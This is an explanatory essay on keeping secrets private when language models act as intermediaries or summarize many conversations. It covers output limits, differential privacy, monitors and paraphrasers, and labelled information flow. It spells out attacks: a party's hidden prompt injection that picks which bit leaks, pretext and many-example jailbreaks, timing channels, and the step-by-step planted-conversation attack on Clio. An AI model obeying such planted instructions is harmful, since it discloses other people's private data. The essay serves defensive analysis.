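The log2 limit restricts how much information leaves a run, but not which information. Suppose Alice and Bob submit business plans, and the model may answer only "first" or "second" to say which is riskier. Alice adds a sentence to her plan that tells the model to answer "first" if Bob's company is about to run out of cash and "second" otherwise. If the model obeys, its answer passes the checker and reveals at most one bit, as agreed. But Alice learns something Bob never agreed to reveal, while Bob believes the answer is a verdict on risk.

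This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that the model should treat as data. It would not work on a circuit, and neither would the comments that a business might plant in its code to fool the regulator's audit. But a model may treat Alice's input as part of its program. She can then choose the yes-or-no question about Bob's plan that is most useful to her, among those the model can answer.

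Input checks don't reliably keep hostile instructions out of free text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that an input can satisfy every formal rule and still contain hostile instructions, and that nobody has found a reliable way to make a model separate instructions from data.

Restricting outputs does work against a related attack, prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues split an AI agent into a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, and a privileged model, which decides what to do. The quarantined model may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. In their online shopping example, it turns each customer review into a pair of integers, one of which rates the reviewer's support for the product from 0 to 10. An attacker can't use such a number to instruct the agent to buy something else. The success rate of injections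 fell to zero in all three of their case studies.

Their threat model excludes inputs that merely mislead the model, so a dishonest review can still score a 10. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar gap in another design, where hostile text in a calendar can change an email's contents but not its recipient.

That may be acceptable for agents. Costa and colleagues rank output types by how much information they can carry. They let the system's owner decide that a true-or-false value from an untrusted source is safe to act on, because the source has at most one bit of influence. Their attacker is an outsider who wants the agent to do something harmful, and one bit is rarely enough for that. Alice is in a better position than this attacker because the intermediary sends her the answer, so she can both choose the bit and read it.

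The two-model design suggests a partial remedy for intermediaries. One run could read only Alice's plan and score it on an agreed form, with ratings for debt, cash reserves and so on. A second run would do the same for Bob's plan, and ordinary code would compare the forms. A hostile sentence in Alice's plan would never share a context with Bob's secrets, so it could change only her own scores, which she could also do by lying in the plan. However, no model would read both documents together, so this wouldn't work well for a question such as whether one novel borrows too much from another.

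### Honest answers add up

A party can also learn too much without manipulating the model. In the age-range example, suppose the first company submits [1, 0, 0, 0, 0], regardless of who its real customers are. The correct answer is 1 if the second company targets the first range and 0 if it does not. After four more runs, with the 1 in a different position each time, the first company knows the second company's entire list.

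A rule against lists with a single 1 would not stop this. The company could instead submit four lists that mark the following ranges:

- the first, second and fourth
- the first, third and fourth
- the second, third and fourth
- the first, second, fourth and fifth

Any set of four true answers fits only one list. Subtracting the first answer from the last gives the fifth position, and the other three answers determine the rest. Each submission looks like an ordinary company with several target groups, and the attack takes one fewer run than before.

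The millionaires' problem is just as vulnerable. Suppose Bob has four million and Alice knows only that his fortune is a whole number of millions from one to ten. She claims to have six million and learns that she is richer, so Bob has at most five. She claims three and learns that she is not richer, so he has at least three. Two more runs, with claims of five and four, leave only four million. Every answer is correct and leaks at most one bit, but each run roughly halves the range, so she needs 32 runs to find a 32-bit fortune.

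Smith contrasts the comparison with a password check, which also has two outputs and scores one bit. A wrong password eliminates only one possibility, so k guesses sort the secrets into k + 1 groups, while k comparisons can sort them into 2^k. After 32 wrong guesses, an attacker has ruled out only 32 of 4.3 billion possible passwords, whereas Alice learns Bob's exact fortune after 32 comparisons. Smith saw this as a difficulty for his measure, since it gives the same score to two tests that reveal very different amounts when repeated.

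Adding up the limits for each run gives a safe bound on total leakage. If k runs permit N1, N2, …, Nk answers, the recipient can see at most N1 · N2 · … · Nk different sequences, so the total leakage is at most the sum of the logarithms of these numbers. This holds even if she chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. The sum may greatly overstate the actual leakage, which can never exceed the size of the secret. An exact calculation would be tighter, but *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) notes that the computation required grows at least exponentially with the number of combined runs.

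Keeping each answer small is therefore worthwhile. In tests of seven language models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the number of bits each answer leaks. Showing the model's reasoning or its token probabilities leaked about half a bit more per query, which is a good reason for an intermediary to release neither.

### Who keeps the count?

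A stateless model keeps no record of earlier runs, so it can't repeat Bob's secret later, but it also can't detect that Alice is extracting the secret piece by piece over 32 runs. Either another component has to keep count across runs, or every run has to require the consent of all the parties.

If Bob must send his figure again for each run, he consents each time, and he would probably become suspicious long before the 32nd request. If the system stores his input and lets others start runs, they can do so without his consent. The research groups' encrypted knowledge bases could work this way, and so could the database in the regulator's audit. The landlord's camera system runs every day by design, so it can release up to 365 bits a year about the tenant. Consent protects Bob only if he understands what he is consenting to, and the four age lists above would look harmless to most people.

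Metere's monitor, for example, keeps a leaky-bucket ledger for each recipient, with an allowance of bits that refills at a set rate. A scanner estimates how much hidden data each message could carry, and the monitor deducts that amount from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

An intermediary would need a ledger that is stricter in three ways. First, the allowance for a secret that stays the same should never refill, because a refilling allowance limits the rate of a leak but not its total. At one bit a day, Bob's fortune would leak completely in 32 days. Second, the ledger should be tied to Bob's secret and count every answer that anyone receives about it, because a separate ledger for each recipient fails if Alice opens several accounts or shares answers with friends. Third, the ledger should deduct the full log2 N bits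 for each run, not an estimate based on the answer, because otherwise the point at which the system refuses to continue could reveal something about the secret.

Such a ledger need not violate the ban on memory, even though it keeps state between runs. It can sit outside the model and hold only a number that does not depend on anyone's secrets.

### Noise and privacy budgets

Statisticians faced the problem of accumulated answers revealing private information long before language models existed. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, writes that privacy remains difficult in data analysis even after an organization controls who can access information, where it flows and how people use it. The published statistics can themselves reveal information about individuals.

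Adding small errors to a database's answers can do little to protect the data, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database of n people, each with one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain disease. An attacker already knows everything else about them and asks how many people in various groups have the bit set to 1. Every answer may be wrong by up to αn, where α is a fraction such as 5%.

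In the simplest attack, the attacker asks about every possible group and then looks for any list of secret bits that fits all the answers to within αn. That list must be correct for all but at most 4αn people. If it were wrong about more, it would have more than 2αn errors in one direction, such as giving 0 for people whose true bit is 1. The attacker has asked about the group made up of exactly those people, and the list's count for that group would differ from the true count by more than 2αn. That is impossible, because both counts are within αn of the same answer. When α is 5%, the attacker therefore recovers at least 80% of the secret bits.

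This takes 2^n questions, which is impractical for more than a few dozen people. But Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack that needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, provided the errors are well below the square root of n, which is 100 for 10,000 people. The companies' age lists are a case with n = 5 and no noise.

These attacks work in practice. Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction. A reconstruction that the US Census Bureau carried out in 2018 led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

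Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of an answer. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, no set of outputs is more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. A small ε means strong protection, because the output would have been almost as likely without any one person's data.

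The guarantee also has a simple composition rule. If one procedure satisfies it with ε1 and another with ε2, releasing both results satisfies it with ε1 + ε2. An organization can therefore set a limit on the total ε, called a privacy budget, and stop answering queries when the budget runs out. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) proves that ε-differential privacy also places an upper limit on leakage as Smith defines it.

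An intermediary could apply this to a YES or NO answer. Suppose the checker passes on the model's answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Changing the input can make either answer at most three times as likely, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. By Smith's formula, the maximum leak per run falls from 1 bit to 0.58. These limits hold even if Alice has steered the model, because the checker adds the noise afterward. But repeated runs weaken the protection, so they need a budget. After ten runs, the answers can shift the odds between two possible secrets by a factor of up to 3^10, or 59,049.

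But differential privacy suits questions about large groups. In a database of a million customers, noise that hides one person barely affects the total. Bob's business plan is his entire input, so noise that hides it also hides the answer. With a privacy budget of 1 split across ten runs at ε = 0.1 each, the checker could report the correct answer only 52.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Differential privacy could help a regulator who wants statistics about customers, but Alice and Bob are better off with a small number of exact answers.

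*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies the same accumulation in ordinary chatbots. Safety filters usually judge one answer at a time, so someone can ask several questions that each look harmless and infer a forbidden answer from the replies. Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure how much the replies together increase the asker's confidence in the forbidden answer. They prove that if a filter limits this gain to ε per reply, k replies yield at most kε plus a term for how the replies depend on each other. Here ε is an amount of information, not the ε of differential privacy. The filter can't use the conversation's history, because the asker can put each question in a fresh context, as Alice does with a stateless intermediary.

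The extra term is necessary because two replies that reveal nothing separately can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a system flips a coin and reports the result, then in the next run reports whether Bob's secret bit matches the coin. Neither report alone gives any information about the bit, but together they determine it. This works only if the system remembers the coin between runs, so a ban on memory prevents it. A running total that counts log2 N bits per run is safe with or without memory, since it counts two bits here for a one-bit secret.

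Glukhov and colleagues also prove that such protection makes a system less useful. Their example of a safe filter withholds answers at random, often enough to keep the expected gain below the limit, and its usefulness to honest people falls in the same proportion. A ledger has a similar drawback. A regulator who needs 40 answers to finish a proper audit will exhaust the budget at the same point as one who wants 40 answers to reconstruct a trade secret.

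## Checking free-text answers for private content

A YES or NO answer often gives too little information to act on, as in the regulator's audit. In one of Duddu and He's examples, two banks hold confidential lists of suspicious accounts and want to know which kinds of fraud, such as the use of shell companies, appear on both. Nobody can list every useful answer in advance.

The log2 N limit still holds for free text, but it is too high to help much. Duddu and He's system lets its model write 48 tokens per question, which can hold about 800 bits, or roughly a name, an address and a phone number.

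The system, called a trusted model environment (TME), uses more machine learning where the 2025 proposal would use a short list of permitted answers. Training makes the main model less likely to repeat secrets, a monitor model screens each answer, and a paraphraser model rewrites any answer that fails. Each safeguard can fail, so the parties have to judge TME by how often it leaked in tests.

### Three tasks

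TME runs an open model inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a record of each step. The owner of the data decides which parts of it are secret. Duddu and He assume that the other parties may send hostile questions and know how the defenses work. They built three tasks from public datasets:

- In the document task, one party holds a private document and the others ask questions about it. One example is a passage on the history of English whose owner wants to protect the names Tyne, Mercia and Early West Saxon. A questioner may learn that the Vikings arrived in the ninth century, but not those names. The dataset has 250 documents with five questions each.
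- In the set task, several parties want to know which categories their private lists share. Three parties who list drugs such as warfarin and aspirin would learn that they all prescribe anticoagulants and anti-inflammatories, but not which ones. The dataset has 250 short Wikipedia texts in 14 categories.
- In the retrieval task, one party holds a private database and the others ask questions that some of its records can answer. The machine's owner must not find out which records those were. The dataset has 1,000 passages and 250 questions.

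The main models were Ministral-8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. All three have between seven and nine billion weights, small enough to share one GPU with the monitor and the paraphraser.

### Training a model to withhold secrets

Duddu and He attacked the models in two ways. One gives a pretext for the question, such as a developer's debugging session, or asks for the text in encoded form. The other puts 24 or more worked examples before the question to get the model to follow their pattern. On the document task, these attacks made the untrained models repeat a secret verbatim in 57% to 100% of cases.

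A model trained on a collection of such questions might learn to resist only those wordings. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead tampers with the intermediate values inside the model. Suppose x is the document, q is the question and h is the set of intermediate values at some layer. LAT adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

max over δ of [ −log(1 − P(secret | x, q, h + δ)) ] + β · KL(trained model ‖ original model)

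Here δ is a change of limited size to the intermediate values, and P is the probability that the output discloses a secret. The logarithmic term is 0 when P is 0, 0.69 when P is 0.5, and 4.6 when P is 0.99.

Training alternates between two steps. The first step searches for the δ that makes a leak most likely, as if an attacker could tamper with the model's internals. The second adjusts the weights so that a leak is less likely even with that δ.

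A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the first term. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term prevents this by penalizing the trained model according to how far its token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Duddu and He also add terms that reward safe answers to ordinary questions.

Training updates only a small add-on, with about 2% as many weights as the model, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training documents are separate from the test documents, so this step does not put any party's secrets into the weights.

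### The monitor and the paraphraser

LAT mostly suppresses verbatim copying. An attacker can still get the model to describe a secret or spell it out letter by letter, so TME sends every answer to the monitor. If the monitor finds no leak, the system releases the answer unchanged. Otherwise the paraphraser removes the protected item and any indirect description of it, and tries to preserve the rest. Qwen3-8B serves as both monitor and paraphraser, and reasons in writing before it decides. If the system can't read the verdict, it treats the answer as a leak.

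The table shows how often released answers in the document task disclosed a secret, including by paraphrase or partial description. The indirect questions ask the model to describe, spell out or encode the secret.

| Model | Questions | Untrained | With LAT | With LAT, monitor and paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | Adversarial | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Ministral-8B | Indirect | 64% | 21% | 2% |
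| Gemma 2 9B | Adversarial | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Indirect | 49% | 34% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Adversarial | 59% | 21% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Indirect | 66% | 19% | 3% |

Results on the other two tasks were similar, with final leak rates between 0% and 5%.

LAT sometimes increased leaks. On ordinary questions about documents, verbatim leaks rose from 0–2% to 5–9%. On indirect questions in the retrieval task, Gemma's leaks rose from 61% to 89%, before the monitor and paraphraser reduced them to 5%. The low final figures therefore depend heavily on the monitor, which caught 93–98% of leaks in the document task but only 75% of OLMo's leaks (39 of 52) in the set task.

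A leak rate of 2% per answer is also less reassuring if the attacker can ask repeatedly. If leaks were independent, 50 questions would produce at least one leak 64% of the time. A system like TME needs a limit on the number of questions as much as a YES-or-NO intermediary does.

In the document task, Duddu and He score answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones, and the safeguards lowered these scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. Gemma's score fell more on the set task, from 0.78 to 0.64. On general tests of knowledge and common sense, the models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points.

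Checking free-text answers takes more time. The main model answers in 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, the monitor takes another 8.6, and a rewrite adds 29.4. The total of about 40 seconds is negligible for two companies waiting for a verdict on a merger, but the response times also create a channel that can leak information.

### Response time as a channel

A model takes longer to write a longer answer, and the machine's owner can measure the time. In the set task, a slow answer would suggest that the parties share many categories. TME avoids this by having the main model pad every short answer to the same fixed number of tokens. The system removes the padding afterward.

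The paraphraser undoes some of this protection because it runs only when the monitor flags an answer. A clean answer takes about 11 seconds and a rewritten one about 40, so anyone who can time the response can tell whether the monitor flagged it. For example, Alice could instruct the model to mention a protected name only if Bob's company is short of cash. The paraphraser would remove the name, but she could still learn from the delay whether the company is short of cash. Running the paraphraser every time and discarding its output when the answer is clean would mostly fix this, but would add about 29 seconds to each clean answer.

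Going by the same times, the system does not seem to check the rewritten text. Answering, monitoring and rewriting take about 40 seconds in total, which leaves no time for the monitor to run again. If the paraphraser misses part of a secret, the system releases that part.

### Secrets that nobody counted

None of the datasets marks which parts of a text are sensitive, so Duddu and He used Microsoft's Presidio tool to find personal names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If Presidio misses a secret, the training does not protect it, the monitor does not look for it, and the evaluation does not count it if it leaks. Duddu and He therefore describe their leak rates as a lower limit.

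The gap could be large for the intended uses. The first example is a patient with chest pain and mildly elevated troponin, a sign of heart damage. Neither detail falls into Presidio's five categories. Most of the secrets in a business plan don't either, so the plan's owner would have to list them by hand.

Duddu and He also dropped every question whose correct answer overlapped with a protected item, which makes sense for measuring accuracy because a model can't both give an answer and withhold it. As a result, the tests show how often a model adds a secret to an answer that didn't need it, but not how much a correct answer gives away. This limit matters for an intermediary because its answers usually depend on the secrets and reveal something about them.

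The judge that decides whether a paraphrase discloses a secret is Qwen3-8B. Duddu and He chose it because it comes from a different family than the three main models, but the monitor is also Qwen3-8B. The judge may well miss the same paraphrased leaks as the monitor, and those leaks would then go uncounted. The count of verbatim leaks avoids this problem because it uses string matching.

The attacks were also fairly mild. For most models, the first method used up to three pretexts from a fixed set of five. Someone trying to extract a competitor's business plan would try many more variations. Duddu and He did also test an attacker who optimizes questions against the monitor, and they report that this was ineffective after LAT.

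### Hiding which record mattered

The retrieval task has a leak that does not depend on the answer's wording. Search systems for language models normally give the model only the few records most similar to a question. In a TEE the records stay encrypted in memory, but the machine's owner may still see which ones the program reads. If a cancer specialist's question makes the program read record 17, an owner who sees this learns something about the patient in that record.

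TME instead goes through the entire database in the same order for every question, a technique that Duddu and He call a carousel. The model processes each record and writes a short note of anything relevant. After the last record, it answers from the notes.

Duddu and He measured how often an observer who sees which records the program reads could guess a relevant one. The rate fell from 0.63 with ordinary search to 0.05 with the full scan. Blind guessing would also achieve 0.05 in a small database, for instance one with a single relevant record among 20.

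The length of a note may also leak information. If a relevant record produces a longer note, the time spent on it could reveal which record mattered. Duddu and He say padding could close this channel, but they leave it to future work. They also exclude attacks on the TEE itself, but *OTRO* (2026) describes one on Intel TDX, the processor technology that TME uses. The attack recovered users' prompts with over 90% similarity from memory accesses made as the software split text into tokens.

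The work required for a full scan grows in proportion to the size of the database. With 80 records, it took almost 27 times as much work as ordinary search. At about two seconds per record, scanning 100,000 records would take more than two days. Several parties can share one scan, which cut the extra work per party by more than half with five parties. Duddu and He argue that any method that completely hides which record mattered must touch every record. They suggest dividing larger databases into clusters and fully scanning only some of them, but they haven't built this.

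### Summaries of many people's conversations

Companies that run chatbots already use models to read private conversations and report what people use the chatbot for, without having employees read them. These systems have thousands or millions of inputs, so they can try to hide each person among the others, whereas an intermediary between Alice and Bob has only two inputs.

Anthropic's system is the best documented. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

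1. A model summarizes each conversation, for example by naming the task, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A larger model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. Another model rates the descriptions for privacy, and the system deletes those that fail.

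Three of the layers are instructions to models, much like TME's monitor and paraphraser. The second layer is a minimum group size, which ordinary software enforces. Tamkin and colleagues say formal guarantees are hard to apply because the output is rich text, so they relied on testing. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies that ran the system, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic also published. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published clusters and failed. The team linked one cluster to a popular open-source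 project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially as a result.

Even with a minimum group size, people can sometimes work out a hidden number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of users in a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. The system suppresses the last category because it is too small, but readers can work out that it contains exactly one conversation. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

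### An attack with planted conversations

A more serious problem is that an attacker can supply the crowd. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease that person mentioned to the chatbot. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker writes a message that mentions the same age, gender and symptom, so that the clustering software is likely to put it with the target's conversation.
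2. The message includes an instruction to the model that describes clusters, which tells it to state the disease. A second instruction around the first tells the summarizing model to copy the text unchanged.
3. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. The cluster then survives only if the target's conversation joins it.
4. The attacker looks for the age, gender and symptom in the published descriptions and reads off the disease.

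Annamalai and colleagues mixed 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset with invented medical ones, and ran the attack on 100 invented targets. The first layer of protection was an instruction to Claude Haiku 3 to omit personal information from its summaries, but 49% of them still included the disease.

When Claude models ran the pipeline, a cautious version of the attack named a disease for 17% of targets and was always right. With Qwen models, it named a disease for 65% of targets and was right 98% of the time. Guessing from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time.

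The attack succeeded less often when there were more conversations. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Claude models ran the pipeline, the attack yielded a disease name for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. In a test with programming conversations, it also extracted 56 of 100 secret access keys, each a random string of 24 characters.

Clio's last layer, a model that rates descriptions for privacy, flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the highest possible rating. The reasons in its output were that the descriptions contained no names or addresses and that the conditions were common. A stronger model in the same role did no better.

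TME's monitor caught 75% to 98% of leaks, probably because its task is easier than that of Clio's rater. The monitor checks the answer against a list of protected items, whereas the rater has to determine what counts as private. An age, a gender and a symptom each look harmless alone, so a model that judges them separately will miss that together they point to one person.

In its 2026 threat model, Anthropic sets aside planted conversations as possible but far too difficult for the reward. An attacker wouldn't know which period a study would cover, and the planted messages would have to survive random sampling and staff review. If a study sampled one conversation in a thousand, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 copies for 49 to be selected, and the target's own conversation would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample.

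Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand, and that malicious groups already run large numbers of automated accounts. In one version of their attack, they also disguised the description as a request for help with a paper on COVID-19 and the disease in question, and a reviewer would probably approve that request. The Imperial College team couldn't have tested any of this because it worked only from finished clusters.

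Anthropic is probably right that the attack is impractical against a chosen person in a large random sample, but in that case the protection comes from the sampling. Larger groups help against someone who only reads the published data, but an attacker who plants conversations can respond by planting more.

An intermediary has no such sampling to protect it. Alice's text always shares a context with Bob's, and getting text into the same context as the target's is the hardest part of an attack on Clio.

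Annamalai and colleagues argue that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have the same weakness, but they haven't tried to attack those systems. OpenAI's looks like the hardest target because its models can only assign labels from fixed lists, and OpenAI publishes only totals that cover at least 100 users. An attacker couldn't make the models write out a disease, but could still fill a group with fake users.

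### Noise that works whatever the model does

One of Google's systems uses differential privacy instead of minimum group sizes. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it analyzes transcripts from Recorder, a voice-recording app on Pixel phones. If a user has opted in, their phone encrypts some of their transcripts and uploads them to a TEE. There, a Gemma model with four billion weights assigns each transcript a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. Ordinary software counts the topics and adds random noise, and only the noisy counts leave the TEE.

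The privacy guarantee does not depend on how the model behaves. An analyst could write a prompt to single out one user, or a user could plant instructions in a recording, and the model might follow them. Its answer would still be one entry in a count, and the noise is large enough to hide one entry. This is why Google lets analysts change the prompt freely.

Fake users don't help an attacker either. Someone who plants 49 entries can subtract them from the total, but that leaves the target's entry plus the noise. Lagzdin and Ramage report ε = 1 per user for the Recorder statistics, which means that changing one person's data makes no output more than about 2.7 times as likely. An attacker who thought a person had a 20% chance of having some disease could raise that estimate to at most about 40%, however many fake users took part.

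Minimum group sizes offer no such limit. Fabricated inputs can make a group look larger than it is, so Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, plan to add minimum sizes only as an option for customers willing to trust whoever runs the system.

The noise has to cover everything that depends on the data, including settings. Google's software chooses some settings automatically, such as how many topics one person may contribute to, by taking the 83rd percentile across users. Suppose Alice has either one topic, "normal", or two, "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker adds 82 fake users with one topic and 17 with two. Alice is then 83rd of the 100 users ranked by number of topics, so the setting equals her number of topics and reveals whether she has the "embarrassing" one. Cheu and colleagues therefore add noise to this step too.

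The guarantee also requires the model to be stateless. The noise is large enough to hide a person only if their data affects no one else's entries. If the model remembered Alice's transcript while it classified the next thousand, her data could shift a thousand labels, and the noise would be far too small. Google's software processes one upload at a time and resets the model's internal state after each.

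The basic guarantee covers a single upload, so a guarantee for each user requires controlling how often each phone uploads. The basic guarantee also assumes that the TEE works, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that side channels such as timing and memory access could still leak data.

In May 2026, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) announced a version in which phones encrypt their numbers so that the server can add them up without decrypting any single one. An attacker who breaks into the TEE would find only encrypted contributions and a noisy total. But this method can only add numbers, so any model has to run on the phone.

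### Getting text back out

Noisy counts show how common a topic is, but only if the analyst asked about it. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) combines differential privacy with written summaries. The system clusters conversations with a noisy algorithm and discards clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. For each cluster, the system keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts, and a model writes a description from those keywords alone.

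The last model receives keywords rather than conversations, so an instruction planted in a message can affect it only by changing which keywords it receives. The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever the model writes, because no computation on a differentially private result can weaken the protection.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania, using a list of diseases as the keywords. At ε = 25, when the attack named a disease, it was right between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, it was right 58% to 100% of the time. The noise sometimes puts a random disease into a description, so the attacker can no longer trust the description. Both settings give very weak privacy guarantees by the usual standards. Formally, ε = 25 allows one person's data to make an output 72 billion times as likely, so the evidence of protection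 at that level comes only from how this one attack performed.

Stronger privacy settings make the summaries much less complete. Urania covered 72% of the topics found by a version without privacy protection when the total ε was about 17, but only 8% when it was about 5. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. A model that compared the remaining descriptions with the unprotected ones chose the private version 62% to 70% of the time, although it gave both very low marks. Rare topics probably disappear first, and they are often the reason for running such a study. The guarantee also covers only one conversation, so someone who discusses an illness in 20 conversations gets much less protection.

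Noise doesn't help Alice and Bob, but Urania's separation of reading from writing can be useful without it. One model could read both parties' inputs and choose up to five keywords from an agreed list of 200. Software would sort the keywords alphabetically so their order carried no information, and a second model would turn them into sentences in a fresh run without access to the inputs. There are about 2.6 billion ways to choose the keywords, so the answer could leak at most about 31 bits, compared with 800 for TME. This limit would hold regardless of the answer's length or how badly either model behaved.

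Alice could still use a prompt injection to choose which 31 bits she gets. The list would also limit honest answers. The two banks could learn that they both have a problem with shell companies, but not that they share a kind of fraud nobody had thought to list.

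## Tracking data with labels in the system around the model

Checking only the final answer can't reveal whose data went into it. The words "shell companies" might come from the lists that two banks agreed to compare, or from a confidential memo that one of them attached by mistake. To track this, a system can label each piece of data with who may read it or how trustworthy it is. Whenever a program derives new data from old, the system computes a new label.

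Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) introduced the mathematics of such labels, using the example of a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories. Data may flow only to a place whose label includes all of the data's categories, so a medical record may go into a file labeled {medical, financial} but not into one labeled {financial}. If a program combines a medical record with a bank statement, the result gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that covers both, {medical, financial}.

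Labels ordered in this way form a lattice. Denning derived the structure from what programs can do. For example, if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, the rules must allow it to flow from A to C, because a program could copy it in two steps. As a result, a system can check each operation separately, and any sequence of secure operations is also secure.

Tracking labels is difficult because information can flow without anything being copied. Suppose `a` is secret, `b` is public and starts at 1, and the program contains the line `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If `b` is still 1 afterward, a reader knows that `a` is not zero, even though the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow, as opposed to an explicit flow, which transfers data directly. Her rule is that a condition's label must be allowed to flow into every variable that any branch could change, whether or not that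 branch runs. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, showed that a compiler could check a program for such flows before it runs, and named Lampson's confinement problem as an important application.

The goal of such rules is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formalized in 1982 without reference to labels. A deterministic program satisfies noninterference if any two runs whose starting states differ only in their secrets end with the same public data. The one-line program above does not, because b ends as 0 if a is 0 and as 1 if a is 5.

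### Why nobody may read the answer

A payroll program can keep Alice's salary apart from Bob's, but a language model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so any word in the context may have influenced any word of the output. The only safe label for the output is therefore the join of all the labels in the context. The output then becomes part of the context for the next step, so labels can only get stricter, a problem called label explosion. After an AI agent has read one confidential file, the system must treat everything the agent writes as confidential, even text unrelated to the file.

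*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating information flows inside a model as an open research challenge. A partial remedy, which Costa and colleagues discuss but do not use, is to estimate which inputs affected the answer and regenerate it from those alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label, but the choice of inputs may depend on the secret ones.

For an intermediary, the problem appears in the first run. Costa and colleagues use labels that list a document's authorized readers, and the join of two labels is their intersection. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. But if Alice's business plan is labeled {Alice} and Bob's is labeled {Bob}, the intersection is empty, so nobody may read a comparison of the two plans, even if it is the single word "first".

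The parties can't fix this by loosening the labels on their inputs. If both plans were labeled {Alice, Bob}, both parties could read the answer, but the labels would also let the model send Alice Bob's entire plan.

Every useful intermediary must therefore declassify, meaning that it deliberately releases information that the labels would otherwise hold back. The release rule might change the answer's label from the empty set to {Alice, Bob} if three conditions hold:

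- Both parties agreed to this model, prompt and run.
- The answer is on the list of permitted outputs.
- The ledger still has enough bits left for both secrets.

Security therefore depends on this rule. Labels still protect data everywhere else, because the model's notes and intermediate values keep the empty reader set. If a bug would write them to a log that a technician can read, the system can block the write. Noninterference can also remain a goal with respect to Carol, whose name is on no label.

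Labels can also describe integrity, or how far data can be trusted. The simplest version has two values, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. A more detailed version lists everyone who could have influenced the data, and the join is the union of these lists. The comparison of the business plans then has no permitted readers and two possible writers, Alice and Bob.

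Robust declassification requires that untrusted data not influence the decision to release a secret. If the model decides what to release, text that Alice wrote influences a decision about Bob's secrets. The release rule should therefore be ordinary code that the parties fix before either of them submits anything. Alice may still steer which answer the model picks from the permitted list, but she can't change the list or add a recipient.

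### Planning without reading the data

Most engineering work on labels for language models concerns AI agents, which call tools such as email and calendars. The usual threat is prompt injection by an outsider. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged and a quarantined model, as Jacob and colleagues also do. CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind system co-designed by Shumailov, added labels to this division.

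Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate such a plan with an agent that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the channel's messages in a variable. The variable's label records where the data came from and who may read it.
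3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address, which the interpreter stores in another labeled variable.
4. Before the interpreter sends the message, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy is an ordinary Python function.

A hostile message in the channel can't add a step, because the program already exists, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. A policy that requires a trusted recipient stops this attack, but it also blocks Bob's real address, which came from the same untrusted channel.

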